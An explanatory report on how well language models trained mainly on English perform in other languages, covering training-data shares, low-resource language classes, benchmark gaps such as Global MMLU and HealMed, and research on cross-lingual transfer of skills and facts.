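# How well language models work outside English, and which languages are hardest for them

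## What does it mean to build a language model mainly for English?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Most large language models are English-centred, meaning that most of the text they learn from, and most of the later training that shapes their behaviour, is in English. They can still write usable Polish, Hindi or Swahili, but how well they write and how reliably they follow the rules their developers trained into them vary a great deal between languages.

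### How a model learns

A fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits text into units called tokens before the model processes it. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word several, but in some scripts a single character can take more than one token.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, facts and how to translate from this one task.

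Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens. For example, a model that gave each correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that raw perplexities from two languages are hard to compare. This is because the average runs over tokens, and tokenizers split some languages into smaller pieces than others.

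A pretrained model only continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers that human or automatic graders prefer. This stage uses far less text than pretraining and can cover far fewer languages. Meta trained Llama 3 on many languages but, according to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), optimised and safety-tuned it for only eight: English, German, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

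Post-training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help building a weapon, while still answering harmless questions. The model learns this from examples, so it isn't guaranteed to refuse harmful requests in a language the examples don't include.

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the smallest version of Llama 3.1. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers. Every layer updates that list using the tokens that came before, and the model uses the list from the last layer to make its prediction. These intermediate numbers are called activations. Researchers can record them or change them while the model runs, so they can check whether a Korean sentence and its English translation have similar activations halfway through the stack.

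### How much of the training text is English

OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on text that was 93% English by word count, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). *Beyond English* (2025) lists French, the next largest language, at 1.8%, Korean at 0.017% and Thai at 0.014%. The Korean text came to 33 million tokens, compared with 181 billion for English.

Meta's Llama 2 (2023) was also trained mostly on English. *MEXA* (2024) reproduces Meta's figures for the training data, which was 89.7% English and 0.06% Korean. The language detector could not identify another 8.4%, part of which was programming code. Meta warned that the model "may not be suitable for use in other languages", a warning quoted in Slator's *English at META*.

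Few developers have published such a table since. For Llama 3.1, *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what companies disclose about pretraining, found only a coarse breakdown: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, put the Llama 3.1 corpus at about 15 trillion tokens, so the multilingual share would be about 1.2 trillion, more than half the size of Llama 2's entire training corpus.

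Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, estimated the language shares of models' training data where developers give no figures. They had each model generate 100,000 passages without any prompt and ran a language detector over the output, assuming that a model writes its languages in roughly the proportions it learned them. For Llama 2, the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with Meta's figures (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). A rank correlation tests the order of the languages and not their exact shares, so the estimates are rough. The estimated English share was 92% for Llama 3.1 (which fits Meta's figure of 8% multilingual text), 75% for Google's Gemma 3, and 73% for Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Another 23% of Qwen 3's output was Chinese, and all other languages together made up less than 4%.

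Some recent open projects do publish token counts. *MrBERT* (2026), which describes a model that analyses text rather than writing it, gives a count for every language. English has 4.12 trillion of the 6.11 trillion tokens (67%), Spanish about 9% and Irish 0.01%. Even a model meant for another language may be trained on little text in that language. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that German made up 7.2% of the data in the main training phase. The model's developers regard this as deliberate over-representation, because the recipe they started from, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, had 5% for all its multilingual data.

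Most pretraining text comes from the web, and the usual measure of the web is Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of 30 languages, reports that English made up 41% of the pages in the March 2026 crawl, German 6.0%, Japanese 5.7%, Chinese 5.0% and Spanish 4.7%. Russian, which the benchmark leaves out, made up almost 10% of a sample that Takase and Honda drew. Developers' selection of text then raises the English share to anywhere from about two-thirds to more than nine-tenths in the models above that have a published or estimated figure.

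These percentages have weaknesses. According to Common Crawl, they come from a detector that can identify 160 languages, labels each page with its main language, and processes only ordinary web pages, not other kinds of document. Burkert and colleagues add that the detector probably undercounts languages written in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer, Tigrinya and Assamese.

### Which languages are low-resource

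Researchers call a language high-, mid- or low-resource according to how much digital text exists to train on, regardless of how many people speak it. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes that later papers still cite. It based the classes on the number of Wikipedia pages in each language, as a stand-in for unlabelled text, and the number of labelled datasets (text that people have annotated for some task) in two large catalogues.

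| Class | Name | Example languages | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Greenlandic, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | The Underdogs | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
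| 5 | The Winners | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The top class has seven languages in it. The bottom class has 2,191, with virtually no text for a model to learn from.

A simpler scheme classifies languages only by their share of Common Crawl. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, mid-resource if it is from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Their high-resource group consists of English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese and Japanese. Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi and Persian are mid-resource, and Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource.

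The two schemes do not always agree. Indonesian is only in class 3, but its 1.1% share of Common Crawl would make it high-resource. Korean is mid-resource by web share, but it is in the top tier of Burkert and colleagues, who also weigh how much work the leading AI companies put into a language. Two papers that both report results for "low-resource languages" may therefore have tested quite different sets of languages. The label covers the quality of text as well as the quantity. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) points out that much of the existing text in languages such as Swahili and Burmese represents the language and its culture poorly.

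The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text it has on the web. Tamil has about 85 million speakers and Basque 750,000, yet each makes up 0.049% of Common Crawl, so Basque has over a hundred times as many pages per speaker. Tagalog has 80 million speakers and a 0.010% share, a quarter of that of Icelandic, which has 370,000 speakers. Burkert and colleagues attribute this to the Philippine internet being largely in English. According to *Chitrakshara* (2026), Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world but makes up about 0.2% of Common Crawl, and Malayalam, another Indian language, makes up 0.017% of one crawl. Wilson and colleagues compare each language's share of web pages with its share of the world's speakers: English has 42.1% of pages and 18.5% of speakers, Chinese 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic 0.7% and 4.1%. Wealth explains part of the pattern. The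 World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* finds that the languages of rich countries are widespread on the web, while those of poorer countries are scarce even where hundreds of millions of people speak them.

### Ways a language can be unusual

A language may also differ from English in its morphology, the way it builds words from smaller meaningful parts. In an isolating language such as Vietnamese, words hardly change their form. English is close to isolating, with a handful of endings like *-s* and *-ed*. A fusional language such as Spanish packs several meanings into one part. In *habló*, "he or she spoke", the ending *-ó* marks person, number and tense.

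Agglutinative languages string parts together, one meaning to each. The Turkish word *evlerimizden* means "from our houses", and it comes apart cleanly:

*ev* (house) + *ler* (plural) + *imiz* (our) + *den* (from)

Polysynthetic languages go further and can put a whole sentence into one word. In Central Alaskan Yup'ik, *tuntussuqatarniksaitengqiggtuq* means "he had not yet said again that he was going to hunt reindeer". Its parts stand for reindeer, hunt, future, say, not yet, again, and he. Speakers build such words as they need them, so a given long word may appear only once in a body of text, or not at all. To handle such a word, a model must have learned its parts.

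The writing system also matters. Text in a non-Latin script shares few tokens with English, and many scripts use more bytes per character, so the same content can take more tokens. Thai, Khmer, Burmese, Chinese and Japanese are written without spaces between words, so the reader has to find the boundaries. The Thai string ตากลม can be read as *ta klom*, "round eyes", or *tak lom*, "to take the air", depending on where the reader divides it.

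In some languages, small marks distinguish words that are otherwise spelled the same. In Yoruba, *ọkọ* means husband, *ọkọ́* means hoe and *ọkọ̀* means vehicle, but people typing on a phone often leave out the tone marks, which makes all three look the same. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally omit most vowels. In other languages, the spelling or script varies. Many people write South Asian languages in Latin letters as well as in the native script, for example. Shani and colleagues describe how this variation hurts models by spreading one meaning across several written forms, so that each form appears less often.

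Finally, the written standard may be far from what people speak, which linguists call diglossia. Arabic is the best-known case. Newspapers use Modern Standard Arabic, while people in Cairo and Casablanca speak varieties that differ from it and from each other. A model can be trained on plenty of Arabic text that contains little of the Arabic its users speak.

Tests also tend to leave out languages with unsettled norms. Burkert and colleagues wanted sentences that educated speakers would agree were right or wrong, so they included only languages with a recognised standard and settled spelling. They included Arabic in its standard form but excluded Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two scripts. This is reasonable for a grammar test, but it leaves the least evidence for some of the languages where one would most expect models to do poorly.

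### Little data, unlike English, or hard in itself

A model may do badly in a language because it had too little text to learn from, because the language is too unlike English for the model to apply what it learned from English, or because the language is hard for any model to learn. People often confuse these causes, although they call for different remedies. More text would fix the first problem. A tokenizer that suits the language, or training on related languages, might help with the second. If a language were hard in itself, the model would need more training on it than on other languages to do equally well.

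Icelandic and Japanese show that a language's shortage of text is separate from its distance from English. Icelandic is a Germanic language like English and uses the Latin alphabet, but it makes up only 0.038% of Common Crawl. Japanese mixes several scripts, doesn't put spaces between words and places the verb at the end of the sentence, yet it is among the languages with the most text on the web. Neither case settles whether any language is hard in itself. Testing that would require training models on the same amount of content in each language, with a tokenizer fitted to each, and checking whether they still did worse in some languages.

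Ordinary comparisons between languages cannot separate the effects of scarce text and unfamiliar grammar, because the two so often occur together. Using a world database of grammatical features, Joshi and colleagues found that 549 of the 1,139 possible feature values occur in languages of classes 0 to 2 but in none of classes 3 to 5. They also cite a 2019 system for matching sentences across languages, which had an error rate of 61% from English to Amharic and 8% from English to Arabic, although both are Semitic languages. They link the gap to nine grammatical traits of Amharic that the languages with more text lack. They may be right, but Amharic also had far less text and has its own script, and any of these differences could have produced the result. Shani and colleagues reviewed studies that try to hold such factors equal and concluded that the gaps come mainly from data and design, and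 rarely from difficulty in the languages themselves.

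## How much worse are current models in other languages?

On exam questions, the strongest models of 2026 do nearly as well in French, Russian or Hindi as in English. In low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Igbo, these models make clearly more mistakes, and smaller or older models can score 20 or more percentage points lower than in English. The measured gap also depends a good deal on the test.

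### Exam questions

MMLU is an English multiple-choice test on subjects from school mathematics to law and medicine. Global MMLU has the same questions in 42 languages. Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, averaged 94.0% across them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic published only the average, so a low score in one language could go unnoticed. A 20-point drop in one language would lower the average by less than half a point.

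Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) gives more detail, with results by language for five models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The table shows their accuracy on Global MMLU, with averages for 15 high-resource, 14 mid-resource and 12 low-resource languages.

| Model | English | High-resource | Mid-resource | Low-resource | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
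| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.4% | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.4% | Yoruba, 86.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.1% | 91.5% | 90.9% | 87.2% | Yoruba, 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% | 92.2% | 91.6% | 85.5% | Igbo, 80.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.9% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 83.8% | Igbo, 76.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.1% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 81.3% | Yoruba, 73.2% |

In high-resource languages, every model scored within about two points of its English result. In low-resource languages, the drop from English ranged from 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to almost 12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The five models were only 1.5 points apart in English but 8 points apart in low-resource languages, so a model's English score is a poor predictor of how well it will do in Yoruba.

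Scores also vary among the low-resource languages. Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% in Nepali and 88.1% in Sinhala, not far below its mid-resource average. Its weakest languages were Igbo, Chichewa, Yoruba, Shona and Somali, all of them African. It got 23.3% of the questions wrong in Igbo, more than three times its error rate of 7.1% in English.

These scores come from models that reason before they answer. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global MMLU with reasoning set to maximum effort than with it turned off, so people who use it without reasoning will probably get worse results than the table shows. The models also differed in how much they reasoned. On a sample of English questions, Gemini 3 Pro used a median of 1,078 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.2 Pro used 127. Some of Gemini's lead in low-resource languages may come from this extra reasoning.

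Anthropic ran the same five models on MILU, a test of knowledge tied to Indian culture in ten Indian languages and English, and found smaller gaps. Each model averaged 2.0 to 2.8 points lower in the Indian languages than in English, and none lost more than 5.1 points in any language. Malayalam, which has very little text on the web, was among the weakest languages for every model, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.3% in it.

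### Understanding a text

Exam questions mostly test what a model already knows. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) instead tests how well models understand a text they are given. It uses 150 articles from the online library of the Jehovah's Witnesses, who employ human translators for a very large number of languages. Five models were given the articles in 18 languages. The questions and answers had to be in English, so only the language of the article changed.

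The main results are for the harder questions, which require the model to draw an inference or combine several parts of the article. da Silva and Eicher scored each answer by the words it shared with a reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An answer with exactly the reference's words scores 1, and an answer with none of them scores 0.

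The models averaged 0.456 when they read the article in English, 0.395 in Portuguese and about 0.379 across the other 16 languages. The average for those 16 languages was 0.077, or 17%, below the English score. But the models lost 0.061 even in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text. They lost only another 0.016 in the other 16 languages, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.013 to 0.020.

Part of the drop from English to Portuguese probably comes from the scoring method. A language model wrote most of the questions and reference answers from the English articles. A model that reads the English article can reuse its wording, but one that reads the Portuguese article has to translate, and it loses marks for choosing an equally good word that isn't in the reference answer. The results for other kinds of question fit this explanation. The gap was 0.024 on simple questions with a fixed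 set of answers, which da Silva and Eicher marked right or wrong, and 0.242 on questions that asked for a detail stated in the article, which they scored by word overlap with the reference answer. The comparison is rough because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question.

Wording does not explain everything, though. Da Silva and Eicher showed people pairs of English answers from the same model, which had read the article in a different language for each answer. In 61.6% of the 138 cases where people had a clear preference, they chose the answer based on the higher-resource language. If the answers were equally good, the figure would be around 50%.

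The average loss is small, but losses differ greatly between languages. The models scored 0.059 lower in Ayacucho Quechua than in Portuguese, 0.048 lower in Aymara and 0.043 lower in Fon, a language of Benin. In Swahili they scored 0.016 higher.

The models may have understood even less of the Fon, Aymara and Quechua articles than these scores suggest. In a small experiment with 36 questions and four models, da Silva and Eicher also asked the questions without providing an article. The models still scored 0.285, using background knowledge and hints in the questions. Adding the article in English raised the score by 0.147, and in Portuguese by 0.087, but the gain was only 0.026 in Aymara, 0.016 in Quechua and 0.006 in Fon.

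All five models did worse outside English. The loss relative to English was smallest for GPT-5.6 Terra (0.062) and Gemini 3.6 Flash (0.063), followed by Kimi K3 (0.078) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.084). Claude Sonnet 5 had the best English score and the largest loss, 0.101. This scoring method most favors models that follow the English wording closely, so the loss relative to Portuguese may be a fairer measure. That loss was 0.009 for Gemini, 0.012 for GPT, 0.019 for Kimi and 0.022 for both Claude and DeepSeek.

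The gap was also larger on other material. On questions that the articles' own editors had written for human readers, the gap to English was 0.152, about twice as large as on the harder machine-written questions. When da Silva and Eicher tested three of the models on FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into many languages, the gap averaged 0.136 and reached 0.300 in Fon. These figures aren't strictly comparable because the mix of questions differed. But the languages ranked in much the same order on FLORES-200 as on the articles (a rank correlation of 0.76 for questions of the same type), which suggests that the differences between languages are real.

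### Medical questions

The choice of model matters much more in some tests than in da Silva and Eicher's. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, with 1,000 examples per language. Some examples were multiple-choice, some asked whether one clinical statement follows from another, and some required a written answer. Two bilingual medical experts checked and corrected the machine translation of every English example.

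The team compared accuracy in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. On questions with fixed answers, the five proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored only 1.9 to 5.5 points lower in the last three languages. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the other nine models, scored 21.7 points lower. Three models with special medical training scored 13.6 to 20.8 points lower, so medical training did not make up for weak language skills.

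Two models with similar overall accuracy could also differ widely in particular languages. Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B both averaged about 65% across the nine languages, but in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, Gemma's accuracy fell by 9.7 points and Qwen's by 26.8. The overall average would be a bad way for a hospital that works in Zulu to choose between them.

These results do not show that open models must do worse than proprietary ones, because the open models in HealMed date from 2024 and 2025, while the newest proprietary models are from 2026. HealMed included DeepSeek-V3, but da Silva and Eicher tested the much newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost no more relative to Portuguese than Claude Sonnet 5 did. A fair comparison would need models of similar age and size.

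Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy in German, Spanish and Portuguese was 2 to 4 points lower than in English. It was about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai, 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. The team counted Thai as a lower-resource language, but the models did about as well in it as in Japanese. The average loss for lower-resource languages was 17 points with Thai included and 22 points without it.

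A judge model scored written answers from ten models on a scale of 1 to 5, using criteria such as completeness, agreement with medical consensus and safety. GPT-5.4 scored 4.31 in the higher-resource languages and 4.35 in the lower-resource ones, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.93 in both. The other eight models all did worse in the lower-resource languages, Qwen2.5-72B by 1.35 points. Across all ten models, 10% of the English responses scored below 3, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu.

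Many of the problems were in the language itself. In Zulu, 64% of the responses had faulty medical terminology, 53% had major fluency problems, and 31% were in the wrong language or switched between languages. In Swahili, the figures were 50%, 40% and 17%. Safety scores were low for 23% of the Zulu responses and 17% of the Swahili ones, which are high rates for medical advice.

### When English is not the best language

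Models trained mostly on English sometimes do better in another language. All five models in Anthropic's February comparison scored higher in Hindi than in English on MILU, by 0.3 to 1.3 points, even though Hindi makes up a small share of the web. This may be because MILU includes questions on Indian history, law and culture, which Hindi text probably covers more fully than English text does. The leads are also small enough that slight differences between the Hindi and English questions could produce them.

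Models have also done better in some other languages than in English on long texts. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim et al., 2025) introduced ONERULER, which tests whether models can find and combine information in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Polish came first among its 26 languages and English sixth. This does not show that Polish is generally a better language for using a model, because the models tested are now old and the tasks are artificial, such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text. Low-resource languages still did badly, and they fell further behind high-resource languages as the texts got longer. In February 2026, Moskvina and colleagues likewise found that models did better in Romance languages than in English.

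In all these cases, models did better than in English only in languages with a fair amount of text, and never in languages such as Fon or Igbo.

### Why the numbers disagree

The results for Swahili vary widely. On Global MMLU, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5.9 points lower in Swahili than in English. On HealMed, the average drop across 14 models was 15.4 points. In da Silva and Eicher's test, the models did better with a Swahili article than with a Portuguese one. Part of this variation comes from the choice of models, since HealMed included several older and weaker ones, and the rest comes from differences in how the tests work.

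Multiple choice makes gaps look smaller, because a model that does not know the answer can still guess it. Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score will be

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Under this assumption, Sonnet 4.6 answered 90.5% of the questions correctly without guessing in English, where it scored 92.9%, and 68.9% in Igbo, where it scored 76.7%. The gap without guessing would be 21.6 points instead of 16.2. This correction is rough because models can often rule out an option or two, but it shows that guessing can hide a quarter of the gap or more.

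Multiple-choice tests also don't measure how well a model writes in a language, because it only has to pick an option. Da Silva and Eicher's test doesn't either, because every answer was in English. Of the tests above, only HealMed's written answers show this, and its overall score leaves out fluency, which the team counted separately. GPT-5.4's equal scores in both groups of languages therefore mean that the judge model rated its medical content as equally good, but they don't show that its Zulu was as well written as its English.

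Another reason is that the strongest models score close to the maximum. Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* ranks models on a shorter version of Global MMLU in 16 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 93.2%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro with 92.2%. Gemini 3 Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro even though it ran without reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro ran with it. Differences this small are weak evidence of which model is better. The ceiling also narrows the gap between languages, because a model that gets nearly every question right in English can improve only in other languages, even if it would still be much better in English on harder questions.

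Translating a test can introduce errors that change models' scores. HealMed tested the same models on the original machine translations and on versions corrected by experts. The experts had rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but their corrections still moved accuracy up or down by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu. These changes are about as large as the whole gap between higher- and lower-resource languages for the best proprietary models. A gap of three or four points on a machine-translated test could therefore come largely from the translation.

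Written answers scored lower with the corrected translations than with the uncorrected ones in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The team suggests that the judge model may have favoured the literal wording of machine translation. If so, a test that uses machine translation and a judge model could overstate how well models handle the natural language of real patients.

Even a good translation doesn't change what the questions are about. Singh and colleagues (2024), who introduced Global MMLU, found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. A question about the United States translated into Swahili tests whether the model can recall American facts in Swahili, not whether it knows what a Kenyan student would learn at school.

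INCLUDE, a benchmark of 44 languages, avoids this problem by taking its questions from regional school and professional exams. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE and 93.2% on Global MMLU. INCLUDE scores cannot show how much of a gap between languages comes from the language itself, because a Greek exam and a Vietnamese exam contain different questions and one may be harder than the other. Translated questions allow a fair comparison between languages but may test the wrong knowledge.

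Most languages are missing from all of these tests. The lowest of Joshi and colleagues' six classes is by far the largest, but da Silva and Eicher's study includes only one language from it, Fon, which had one of the three worst results. A benchmark needs translators and enough written material, so it tends to include the better-served low-resource languages. An average for "low-resource languages" therefore probably overstates how well models work in the languages that nobody has tested.

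### Is the gap closing?

The gap to English on exam questions is shrinking. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the average gap on Global MMLU fell from 5.4 to 4.4 points, while the English score stayed almost the same. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.3% in Yoruba and from 78.8% to 84.1% in Hausa, but fell slightly in Igbo, from 77.9% to 76.7%.

Averages over the 42 languages have risen further since then, from 90.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 92.5% for Opus 5 and 94.0% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's average is about as high as Opus 4.6's score in English alone. English scores were already close to the ceiling in February, so most of this rise probably came from other languages.

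The most recent gains are too small to mean much. Fable 5.1 scored 0.4 points more than the 93.6% that Anthropic reported for Fable 5 in September. But Anthropic had earlier reported 93.2% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, so two measurements of essentially the same model also differed by 0.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run of the test.

Anthropic's models have also improved unevenly. Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0% on Global MMLU, up from 88.7% for Sonnet 4.6, but scored 89.3% on MILU, down from 89.6%. Over the same period, the larger Opus model rose from 89.6% to 92.1% on MILU. People who use a cheaper model may see little of the improvement.

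The gap between the best models and the rest is similar in translation. Burkert and colleagues report that the average translation score in low-resource languages has risen from 0.33 to 0.51, while the best models reach about 0.74.

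## Why does training on English text help with other languages?

Models trained mainly on English learn other languages in two ways. Their training text is labelled English but includes some text in other languages, and much of what they learn from English is also useful in other languages, an effect called cross-lingual transfer. This transfer is limited because all the languages share the model's finite capacity, and because models seem to transfer facts between languages much less easily than skills.

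### Other languages in "English" text

By 2021, several teams had reported that models trained on supposedly English-only text did surprisingly well in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, found other languages in the training text. They ran a language detector over every line of five common English corpora and a large sample of a sixth. Each corpus had between about 300,000 and 400 million tokens in other languages. Even C4 contained some, although its developers had used a classifier to remove non-English text.

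The training corpus for RoBERTa, a 2019 model from Facebook, had 28.3 billion tokens of English and 222 million of other languages, or 0.78% of the total. The non-English text was spread very unevenly. Albanian had the most, with 42.5 million tokens, nearly all from a single news collection. Spanish had 40.3 million and German 37.8 million, while Hindi had 1.6 million, Swahili about 48,000, Chinese about 45,000 and Basque 7,000.

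These counts are rough. Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Across the corpora, most of these lines were in another language, but in one corpus of stories more than a quarter were English, often dialogue in non-standard spelling. A few lines paired a foreign word or sentence with its English translation, which gives a model direct evidence of how the two languages correspond.

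Blevins and Zettlemoyer tested whether the leaked text mattered by measuring how well a simple classifier could label nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from a model's activations, in more than 50 languages. For the large version of RoBERTa, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of leaked text (a rank correlation of 0.67) than with grammatical similarity to English (0.30). The correlation with leaked text was weaker for Google's BERT (0.34 for the base version) and T5 (0.13), probably because their tokenizers replaced many non-Latin characters with a placeholder for unknown text, which left the models less to learn from.

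A correlation does not prove that the leaked text caused the ability. Retraining the models on text that is certain to be English only would test this directly, but Blevins and Zettlemoyer thought this nearly impossible at such a scale, because language detectors make mistakes and nobody can check billions of lines by hand.

Small shares also mean more than they used to, because corpora have grown so much. A language that makes up 0.1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus has

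10,000,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000,000,000 tokens

Ten billion tokens is about 300 times the amount of Korean text in GPT-3's training data, and more than three times BERT's entire training corpus. Even a language that made up only 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token corpus would have 100 million tokens.

### Why a model reuses what it learned

A model trained on English learns something about other languages from the text in those languages that leaks into its training data. Transfer from English lets it learn more from that text than it could from the text alone, because it uses the same weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for every language.

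Suppose a model has learned from English that "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are" and not "is". This requires finding the subject, "keys", and ignoring the nearer noun, "cabinet". The model is then trained on the Spanish equivalent, *Las llaves del armario*, which should continue with *están* and not *está*. At first it predicts badly, so training adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The middle layers can already find subjects in English, so instead of developing a separate way to find them in Spanish, the model may need only a small change in its early layers to give the Spanish words activations that the middle layers can handle. The last layers then need to learn to produce the Spanish verb. The change in the early layers also helps with many other Spanish sentences, so later training reinforces it.

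Models align their representations of different languages without being programmed to. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* that this happens because languages need similarly structured representations, and aligning them uses less of a model's limited capacity. In support, they found that the activations of models trained separately on different languages matched fairly well after a simple linear transformation, even though the models shared no weights.

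Researchers also tested what happens when languages share fewer of a model's weights. They trained small eight-layer models on English and either French, Russian or Chinese. They then taught the models in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and tested them in the other language. When each language had its own copy of the first three layers, average accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points. With separate copies of the first six layers, it fell by 22.6 points, and in Chinese the models did little better than guessing.

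### Do languages need to share words?

*How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) tested a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. The model learned to recognise names in one language and then had to find them in another. It scored between 40% and 70% even when the two languages had almost no tokens in common. This cast doubt on researchers' first suspicion, that training in one language helps with another because words such as "Paris" and "DNA" appear in both.

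K, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*. They created "Fake-English" by consistently replacing each character in English text with a different one. Fake-English has the grammar and word frequencies of English but shares no tokens with any real language. They trained models on Spanish, Hindi or Russian together with either real or fake English. They then taught each model the same sentence-comparison task in that English and tested it in the other language, where random guessing would score about 33%.

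| Tested in | With real English | With Fake-English | With Fake-English and shuffled words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3% | 70.9% | 62.5% |
| Russian | 66.4% | 65.7% | 53.6% |
| Hindi | 60.1% | 59.6% | 43.1% |

Removing all shared tokens lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Shuffling the words in the pretraining text, which hid any similarity in word order, lowered it far more. Replacing the Spanish, Russian or Hindi sentences with random words, while keeping only the frequency of each word, reduced accuracy almost to chance. So the models relied mostly on the structure of the languages. Wu and colleagues used a different method and got a similar result for shared tokens. Giving the two languages entirely separate vocabularies lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on average.

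Later evidence suggests that shared words matter more. A 2023 review, *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found mixed evidence on whether they help. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025) compared models with different kinds of vocabulary overlap. Models with no overlap did substantially worse for every language pair, both at comparing sentences and at answering questions. Shared tokens with similar meanings in both languages helped most, even though they made up only 10–20% of the text. Transfer can happen without shared words, but how much they add depends on the models and the task.

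### Facts cross less easily than skills

A model that learns to compare sentences in English and can then do so in Spanish has transferred a skill. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model would also know in Spanish a fact it had read only in English. They couldn't test this with real facts, because nobody knows how often each one appears in each language of a huge corpus. So they invented 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted each fact into the training text a set number of times in each language, from 0 to 1,000, and then tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

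For questions in language A, they fitted the equation

accuracy = *a* + *b*(A) × times seen in A + *b*(B) × times seen in B

and divided *b*(B) by *b*(A). A result of 100% means that reading a fact in language B helps as much as reading it in A, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. The average over both directions was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian in models with 360 million parameters (another word for weights). With 7 billion parameters, the score was still only 5.9%.

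To find the cause, the team trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers, much like English and Fake-English. The score was −2.6%, so separate tokens were enough to prevent the models from sharing facts between the copies, even with identical grammar. When the team made matching tokens in the two copies share 20% of their initial representation, the score rose to 8.6%, and at 50% it reached 82.7%.

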